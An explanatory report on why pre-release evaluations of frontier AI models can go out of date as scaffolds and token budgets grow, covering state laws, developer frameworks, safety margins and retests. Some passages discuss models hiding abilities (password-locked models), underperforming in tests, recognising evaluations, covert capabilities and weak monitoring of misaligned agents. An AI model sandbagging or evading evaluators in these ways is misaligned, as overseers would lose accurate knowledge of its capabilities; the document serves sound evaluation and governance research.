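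A developer could therefore test its model in a basic scaffold with a small token budget, describe the test accurately and comply. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew of the 60% result and still cited the 40% as proof of safety might violate the ban, though it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The laws define "deploying" a model to include making it available for "combination with other software". Harm from such a combination counts as a catastrophic risk if the model materially contributed to it, the risk was foreseeable, and the harm was large enough (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). A scaffold built by an outsider can therefore be part of the risk that a developer has to manage. The developer's framework determines how far it looks for such scaffolds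 when testing.

A developer must publish new assessment results when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The laws do not define "substantially modified". Each large developer sets out in its framework how it decides, so it could choose whether to count a powerful new scaffold of its own. An outsider's scaffold does not trigger the requirement, because the developer has not deployed anything new. The laws also require a yearly review of the framework, but not of the model.

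Authorities would be certain to learn of an outsider's scaffold only after serious harm. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. Publishing a scaffold that breaks into 60% of simulated networks is not an incident under any of the three laws. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), a memo from when the governor signed the original bill said that a report on a model modified by an unaffiliated third party could describe the limits of the developer's knowledge. The amended law's reporting section has no such sentence.

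The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* adds an annual independent audit. The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls, but does not have to test the model. A developer could pass with a weak evaluation if that was all it had promised, although an auditor may notice if it did less elicitation than its framework promised.

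### The developers' own frameworks

The state laws require companies to follow their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters more than it did when they were voluntary. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for its first failure to follow its framework. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic published the first such framework in 2023, that 11 other companies followed, and that these documents became a basis for the laws in California, New York and the EU. Companies can still change their frameworks, though in California a developer that makes a material change must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It does not need approval.

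Anthropic has already changed its rules substantially. A 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy required an assessment of whether a model was unlikely to reach dangerous thresholds "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". This covered scaffolds that anyone might build, unless they were surprising. It also required a forecast, and work by Lifland and colleagues shows that such forecasts are very uncertain.

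Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in effect since April, consists mainly of recommendations for the whole industry, a safety roadmap, risk reports and governance. It sets rules for the scope, timing and external review of the risk reports. A series of reports can cover scaffolds that have appeared since the last one, which a single test before release cannot do. How well this works depends on how hard Anthropic looks for new scaffolds. GovAI thinks it is better, on balance, for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it will not follow in practice.

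OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework has the most direct wording on scaffolds. Its tests are meant to approximate what a relevant adversary could get out of the model, using the best scaffolds available at the time. It also covers new agent systems that substantially raise capability, and significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. A new OpenAI agent built on an old model could therefore require a new assessment, though an outsider's agent does not directly require one.

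The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework calls for evaluators to give the model suitable scaffolds, so that the tests also reflect systems people are likely to build with it. The framework relies on alert thresholds, a form of safety margin meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. In the example, an alert threshold of 35% would have caught the model at 40%. Both companies may have changed their wording since, as Anthropic did.

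A company's practice can also differ from what its framework requires. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared developers' published practice with the EU Code's standard. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it noted flexible token limits in cyber tests and results from five attempts per task in tests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a task counted as solved after any success in five independent attempts, a 30% success rate per attempt would become about 83% per task.

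### Which scaffolds the rules cover

The table shows how each rule would apply to a scaffold that the developer builds and to one that a customer or stranger builds after release.

| Rule and status in December 2026 | Developer's own scaffold | Someone else's later scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, which the Commission can now enforce | Covered. A material change requires a new assessment before release | Partly covered. Tests must match likely misusers and uses, and a material change in use requires an updated report. No fixed margin or deadline |
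| California SB 53: in force | Depends on the developer's framework. No definition of "substantially modified" | No new assessment. The developer reports an incident after serious harm |
| New York RAISE Act: from 1 January 2027 | As in California | As in California, and the developer may argue that someone else is responsible |
| Illinois SB 315: from 1 January 2027, frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, with a yearly audit of compliance | As in California. The audit need not look for such scaffolds |
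| Anthropic's policy: version 3.1 since April 2026, based on risk reports | Covered in the 2025 text as a post-training enhancement | Covered in the 2025 text if widely accessible and not surprising |
| OpenAI's framework: text of April 2025 | Covered. A much more capable agent can require its own assessment | Covered only as far as the best scaffolds at the time of testing resemble it |
| Google DeepMind's framework: text of September 2025 | Covered through suitable scaffolds in the tests | Partly covered, by testing for likely systems and setting early alert thresholds |

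The EU Code and the three state laws do not set a token budget or a number of attempts, though the Code mentions test-time compute. Both settings can change a score greatly, so two developers could follow the same law, test equally capable models and publish very different results.

### Restricting particular models

In June 2026 the US government restricted individual models. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* reports that the Trump administration shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, then allowed the company to resume releasing it to a limited group of government-approved organisations. The administration also asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only as a limited preview for now, because of national security concerns. Anthropic was still negotiating over access to another model, Fable 5.

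Security experts told Axios that other tools already rivalled these models at finding and exploiting unknown flaws. AISLE, Stanislav Fort's company, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in Curl, a widely used software library, while Claude Mythos Preview found one. AISLE's scaffold combines proprietary models with open models fine-tuned for security work. Phil Venables, a former security chief at Google Cloud, said that companies without access to Mythos could run GPT, Claude Opus or Gemini on their own code and still find plenty of flaws.

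The Curl figures are weak evidence that such tools match the restricted models. They leave out how much time or money went into each search, and Mythos Preview was an earlier model than Mythos 5. AISLE also sells this kind of service. The figures count flaws found, and finding flaws is the part of the work where pipelines of cheaper models do best. The case for restricting a model is stronger if the main concern is long attacks on networks, where the strongest models have had a clear lead.

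Unlike the laws, an access limit covers every scaffold that people might build on the restricted model, including those nobody has thought of yet, because outsiders cannot use the model. But it has no effect on scaffolds built on other models, so its value depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of the best alternative in a good pipeline, and for how long.

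## How long a model's evaluation stays valid

Under most current rules, a developer evaluates a model before release and can rely on the result until it changes the model or learns of a new risk. Critics argue that the result can go out of date while the model stays the same. Their argument has four steps:

1. Release fixes the model's weights, and the evaluation describes those weights in the evaluator's setup.
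2. After release, scaffolds improve and token budgets grow.
3. Many people can add these things cheaply, without asking anyone.
4. A model that passed its evaluation may therefore power a dangerous system later, although nobody has retrained it.

Davidson and colleagues made a large part of this argument in a 2023 survey. Training GPT-4 had cost about $50 million in computing, so rules based on the size of training runs would cover the few organisations able to build such a model but miss the many people who can cheaply improve it afterwards. The survey cites two agents from that year as early warnings. One researched a person on the internet and drafted a personalised phishing email, with several critical mistakes. The other connected a model to robotic hardware for synthesising chemicals.

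### How well each step holds

A released model's weights stay fixed, but how long its evaluation has to stay valid depends on who holds them. A developer that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model and usually replaces it within a year or so, so the evaluation has to hold only that long. People who download a model can use it indefinitely.

Evidence that uplift keeps growing is much stronger for token budgets than for scaffolds. On AISI's cyber tasks, a budget 20 times larger made frontier models' time horizons about seven times as long. The strongest models' scores on coding and office work mostly differ by a few points between competent scaffolds, and developers keep training new models to do what scaffolds used to do for them. Older models do not get that training, so they may keep gaining from scaffolds that their successors no longer need. Davidson and colleagues expected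 some techniques, such as majority voting, to give one-time gains, and saw more room for improvement in tools and agent designs.

Almost anyone with money can buy a larger token budget, but many of the other large gains have come from developers. In METR's experiment with GPT-4, OpenAI's fine-tuning helped far more than METR's work on the scaffold, and the team of 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem ran inside OpenAI. A developer knows when it has built such a system, so a rule can require it to test the system first. Such a rule is harder to apply to outsiders' pipelines. Fort's scan of the FreeBSD kernel ran on an OpenAI model and cost less than $100, but OpenAI had no part in designing the pipeline.

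Even a large gain leaves a model harmless if it started far below the dangerous level. By the time a good scaffold makes an old model dangerous, the people using it may have a newer model that can do the same things without a scaffold, and then the old model adds little risk. The old model adds the most risk when outsiders can get it but not the new one, as happened in June 2026 when the US government limited access to Claude Mythos 5.

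### The dispute over an overhang

Some critics believe that released models have a large capability overhang, meaning abilities that nobody has yet drawn out. They point to GPT-3, whose users kept finding new abilities long after its release in 2020. Companies put far more work into building the next model than into studying the current one, so on this view the overhang never runs out. A safety threshold could then fail without anyone noticing, because by the time a test shows that a model has reached it, better prompts or scaffolds might already take the model well past it.

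Sceptics reply that developers now do most of this work themselves. Reinforcement learning trains a model on huge numbers of tasks with checkable answers, so the model should perform near its best on similar tasks. They argue that if the overhang were large, someone would have brought a year-old model up to today's level. They accept that enormous token budgets add something, perhaps as much as 6 to 12 months of progress, but consider them too expensive to be practical.

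The sceptics have the better evidence on coding, where scaffolds now make little difference to strong models. They are less convincing on budgets, since AISI's 50-million-token runs cost about $10 each, and on open-ended work, where a few sentences of advice and a fresh copy of the agent roughly doubled the score in one experiment.

An evaluator can allow for an overhang without measuring it. Suppose a model completes eight-hour programming tasks but only one-hour office administration tasks. The evaluator could assume that better elicitation would raise the office figure to eight hours too, and ask whether a model with that ability would be dangerous. If not, the true size of the overhang doesn't matter. This reasoning fails if the model has an undetected hazardous ability that exceeds its programming skill, or if it underperformed in the programming tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August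 2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise evaluations more often than the company believes.

### What one good test can cover

Unlike a test of a single product, a model evaluation can apply to systems that nobody has built yet. If an evaluator gets close to the best performance that any plausible scaffold could produce, the result is an approximate upper limit on the performance of every system built on that model.

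Suppose 10,000 companies sell products based on one model. A cyber evaluation with AISI's larger budget costs about $5,000, so testing every product once would cost about $50 million, and the companies would change their products a few months later. Evaluating the model once with a hundred times that budget would cost about $500,000. Most of the products would also be worse at hacking than the evaluator's agent, because their designers built them for other tasks.

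However, a test can set an upper limit only if the model fails some of it. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without harder tasks. METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It based that judgement on the test results, trends in earlier models and a little information from Anthropic. METR also saw the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success. A better scaffold might fix some of those failures.

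The evaluator's elicitation also has to be good, and evaluators rarely check this. METR's 2024 guidelines suggested testing the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, which researchers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. If the evaluator cannot bring out the ability without the password, the procedure is too weak. The guidelines also proposed that a second team try to beat the evaluator's result, and that evaluators later compare their forecasts with what agents built on the model achieved. Regular checks of this kind would help settle the dispute over the overhang more than further argument would.

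### When the finding depends on limited ability

How much later uplift matters depends on why the evaluator judged a model safe. A developer can argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that it is unlikely to try, or that safeguards would stop it. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tries, if able}) \times P(\text{safeguards fail, if it tries}).$$

Take two invented models. The first has a 1% chance of being able to cause the harm, a 50% chance of trying if it can, and safeguards that would fail 20% of the time. The second is certainly able, but has a 1% chance of trying and safeguards that would fail 10% of the time. Both have a risk of 0.1%. Now suppose new scaffolds and larger budgets raise the first model's chance of being able to 20%. Its risk rises to 2%, while more ability of the same kind leaves the second model at 0.1%. (In reality, a more capable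 model might also get past the safeguards more often.)

Anthropic's August 2026 report resembles the first case. It covers risks from the company's models up to 15 July, including an unreleased internal model. Its argument on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues harmful aims of its own, begins with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that argument for METR. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the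 public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was relatively lightweight and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If the risk is called low mainly because the model's ability is limited, any rise in ability weakens that argument. A result measured with a small budget, or with one agent when the company runs hundreds, would be poor support for it. Here the main concern is the use of models inside Anthropic, so most of the uplift would come from the company's own staff. They can anticipate it and test again before giving an agent more tokens or wider access.

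### Safety margins and a worked example

A developer can allow for later uplift by starting protections at a capability level below the one it considers dangerous. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in 2023, counting a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time and the threshold as met if the model passed half of the tasks. The 10% rule allows for repeated attempts, since a model with a 10% success rate has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. It doesn't account for tasks that the model never solves because the budget is too small or a tool is missing.

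AISI's time horizons show how large a margin has to be when the official test uses a small budget. Suppose a regulator requires strong protections once a model's 80% horizon on cyber tasks reaches 10 hours. Developers test with 2.5 million tokens and divide the limit by a margin $m$, so protections start when the measured horizon reaches $10/m$ hours. The frontier models had a horizon of 2 hours at that budget and 14 hours with 50 million tokens, which is over the limit. A margin of at least 5 would have triggered the protections. If the limit were 14 hours, the margin would have had to be at least 7.

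The table applies several margins to three models. The first two use AISI's figures. The third is an invented older model that gains less from a larger budget.

| Official test and margin | Protections start at | Frontier model: 2 h at 2.5 million tokens, 14 h at 50 million | Recent model: 40 min, then 4 h | Older model: 1.5 h, then 3 h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million tokens, no margin | 10 h | Missed | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
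| 2.5 million tokens, margin of 5 | 2 h | Restricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| 2.5 million tokens, margin of 7 | 1 h 26 min | Restricted | Unrestricted | Restricted needlessly |
| 2.5 million tokens, margin of 16 | 37 min | Restricted | Restricted needlessly | Restricted needlessly |
| 50 million tokens, margin of 2.3 | 4 h 21 min | Restricted | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |

The margin of 5 gives the right answer for all three models, but nobody could have known that from the small-budget test. A cautious regulator would choose at least 7, and might add an allowance for errors in the horizon itself, which depends on how long people take to do the tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor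 of 2.3 in either direction. AISI's tasks are different, but most of their human times are only expert estimates, so the error could easily be as large. Multiplying 7 by 2.3 gives the margin of 16. That margin would restrict the recent model, even though 4 hours multiplied by 2.3 is still under the limit.

AISI's small-budget horizon has been doubling every 67 to 91 days, so a margin of 7 starts protections about six to eight months earlier than no margin would. That whole period is justified for models that gain sevenfold from a larger budget, but for models that only double, four to five months of it is unnecessary. During those months, researchers and companies go without a model that poses no special danger.

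Testing with 50 million tokens removes most of the problem, because a margin is then needed only for measurement error. The larger test costs about $5,000 for 100 tasks, far less than months of unnecessary restrictions. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports AISI's warning that cheap evaluations could distort decisions about whether to release a model, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive".

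The larger test still doesn't measure what 500 million tokens or a future scaffold would add. The 80% success rate is also a better standard for a buyer who needs reliable work than for an attacker who can keep trying. If the fitted slope $\beta$ is 1, the same model's 50% horizon is four times as long, 56 hours instead of 14, so the choice of success rate can matter almost as much as the budget.

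A margin also requires someone to notice when a model has entered it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which drew on extensive non-public data, agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated AI research since its previous report. If developers can change the threshold, a margin offers less protection than its size suggests.

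### Curves and retests

Publishing a capability curve would let readers choose their own budget, and can show roughly when an evaluation will go out of date. Suppose a model reaches the dangerous level when an attacker spends $1,000 on tokens per task, and evaluators think attackers would spend at most $100. If the cost of running the model halves every year, attackers could reach that level for $100 after $\log_2 10$, or about 3.3, years. This matters little for a hosted model that the developer withdraws after one year, but people may still be using an open-weight model after 3.3 years. Measuring the curve requires long runs, and the result describes only one scaffold. A regulator would still have to decide which point on the curve counts.

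Retesting catches changes that nobody forecast. The EU's Code of Practice asks for an update on the most capable models every six months. A fixed period is easy to check, but as progress speeds up, more changes between updates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. At twice the speed, six months brings as much change as a year did before.

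Anthropic's reports show how quickly an assessment can become outdated. Its February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By early April Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, which the February assessment did not cover. The next report was published on 14 August, with a coverage date of 15 July. METR's review of its misalignment section appeared on 20 October, 97 days after the coverage date. At the rates AISI measured with its smaller budget, frontier models' horizon on cyber tasks would have become 2.1 to 2.7 times as long in those 97 days.

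A retest can also follow an event, such as a new scaffold that beats the official one by more than the usual difference between reruns, a tenfold fall in the price of tokens, or a new kind of tool. This catches changes between scheduled tests, but somebody has to watch for them, and the developer has a commercial reason to decide that a change is minor. Evaluators could keep the cost down by rerunning only the tasks the model failed. But a task the model solves 20% of the time may pass on a second try even if nothing has changed, so they should also rerun the same failures in the old scaffold and compare the results.

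Retesting a model achieves little if a bad result doesn't require any action. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a dispute between the policy advocate Nathan Calvin and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Calvin criticised the third version of the company's scaling policy for abandoning commitments to slow down or stop, regardless of what other companies did, if Anthropic could not provide enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility helps when a threshold is badly drawn, but it also means that a retest showing a sixfold rise in the time horizon might lead only to a new paragraph in the next risk report.

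### Deployed systems and use after release

An evaluation may describe a setup whose scaffolds or safeguards differ from those in use. Anthropic began deploying models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on contractors' chats for the next eleven months. The 133 million figure counts all of those chats, whatever their subject. Even a perfect test of the filters would not have covered any of them, and only a check of the systems in use could have revealed the gap.

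Checking every product is impractical, but a developer can check its own few, especially those with the largest budgets and the widest access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) took this approach to the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally. This pilot assessed the risk from misaligned agents between 16 February and 16 March. Anthropic had instead argued, in its first report on sabotage by its models, published in 2025, that its conclusion about Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models within a stated scope, as METR (2025) noted in its review. Limiting an assessment to a fixed period makes it less ambitious, and the company has to repeat the work. METR's approach also depends on companies giving outsiders access.

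Davidson and colleagues suggested that monitoring how customers use a model could reduce the need for exhaustive testing and large safety margins. A developer that sees the model's inputs and outputs can notice a customer building a dangerous system, then switch off features or limit how often that customer can call the model. Because these limits respond to what people actually build, harmless users aren't restricted based on a forecast. But monitoring requires the developer to inspect private work, and the developer sees only its own part of a pipeline. Someone who splits a harmful job among several companies' models may look harmless to each company.

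### Rules for systems, and models with public weights

Some duties could fall on the people who build or run a system. A company that connects a model to laboratory robots, for example, could be required to test the combination, keep records of what the agent did and report serious failures. Such rules would cover systems that combine several companies' models, which no single developer's evaluation describes well. They also would not affect ordinary uses of a model, as a restriction on the model itself would.

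These duties are hard to enforce when anyone can download the weights. Users run the model on their own machines, so no company can suspend their accounts or read their logs. A scaffold can be a few hundred lines of code, and its author can publish it anonymously. Watching for unusual spending on computing would not help much either, because a run of 50 million tokens can cost about as much as a lunch. Regulators could still reach companies that host open models or sell products built on them, but people planning an attack could avoid those companies.

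The evaluation before release matters much more for an open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall the copies to add protections after a bad retest. The evaluation must also account for fine-tuning by outside users, who may remove the model's refusals and train it for a specific task, so testing with prompts and scaffolds alone is not enough.

Open-weight models' lag behind the frontier gives less protection than it appears to. In 2025 they were 6 to 10 months behind on cyber tasks, and by AISI's measurements a large token budget is worth 6 to 8 months of progress. If open models gain about as much from extra tokens as frontier models do, a user with a large budget may already be able to match what the best closed model achieved in a small-budget test. A developer deciding whether to publish weights should therefore test with the budgets that users will be able to afford over the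 years the model stays in circulation.
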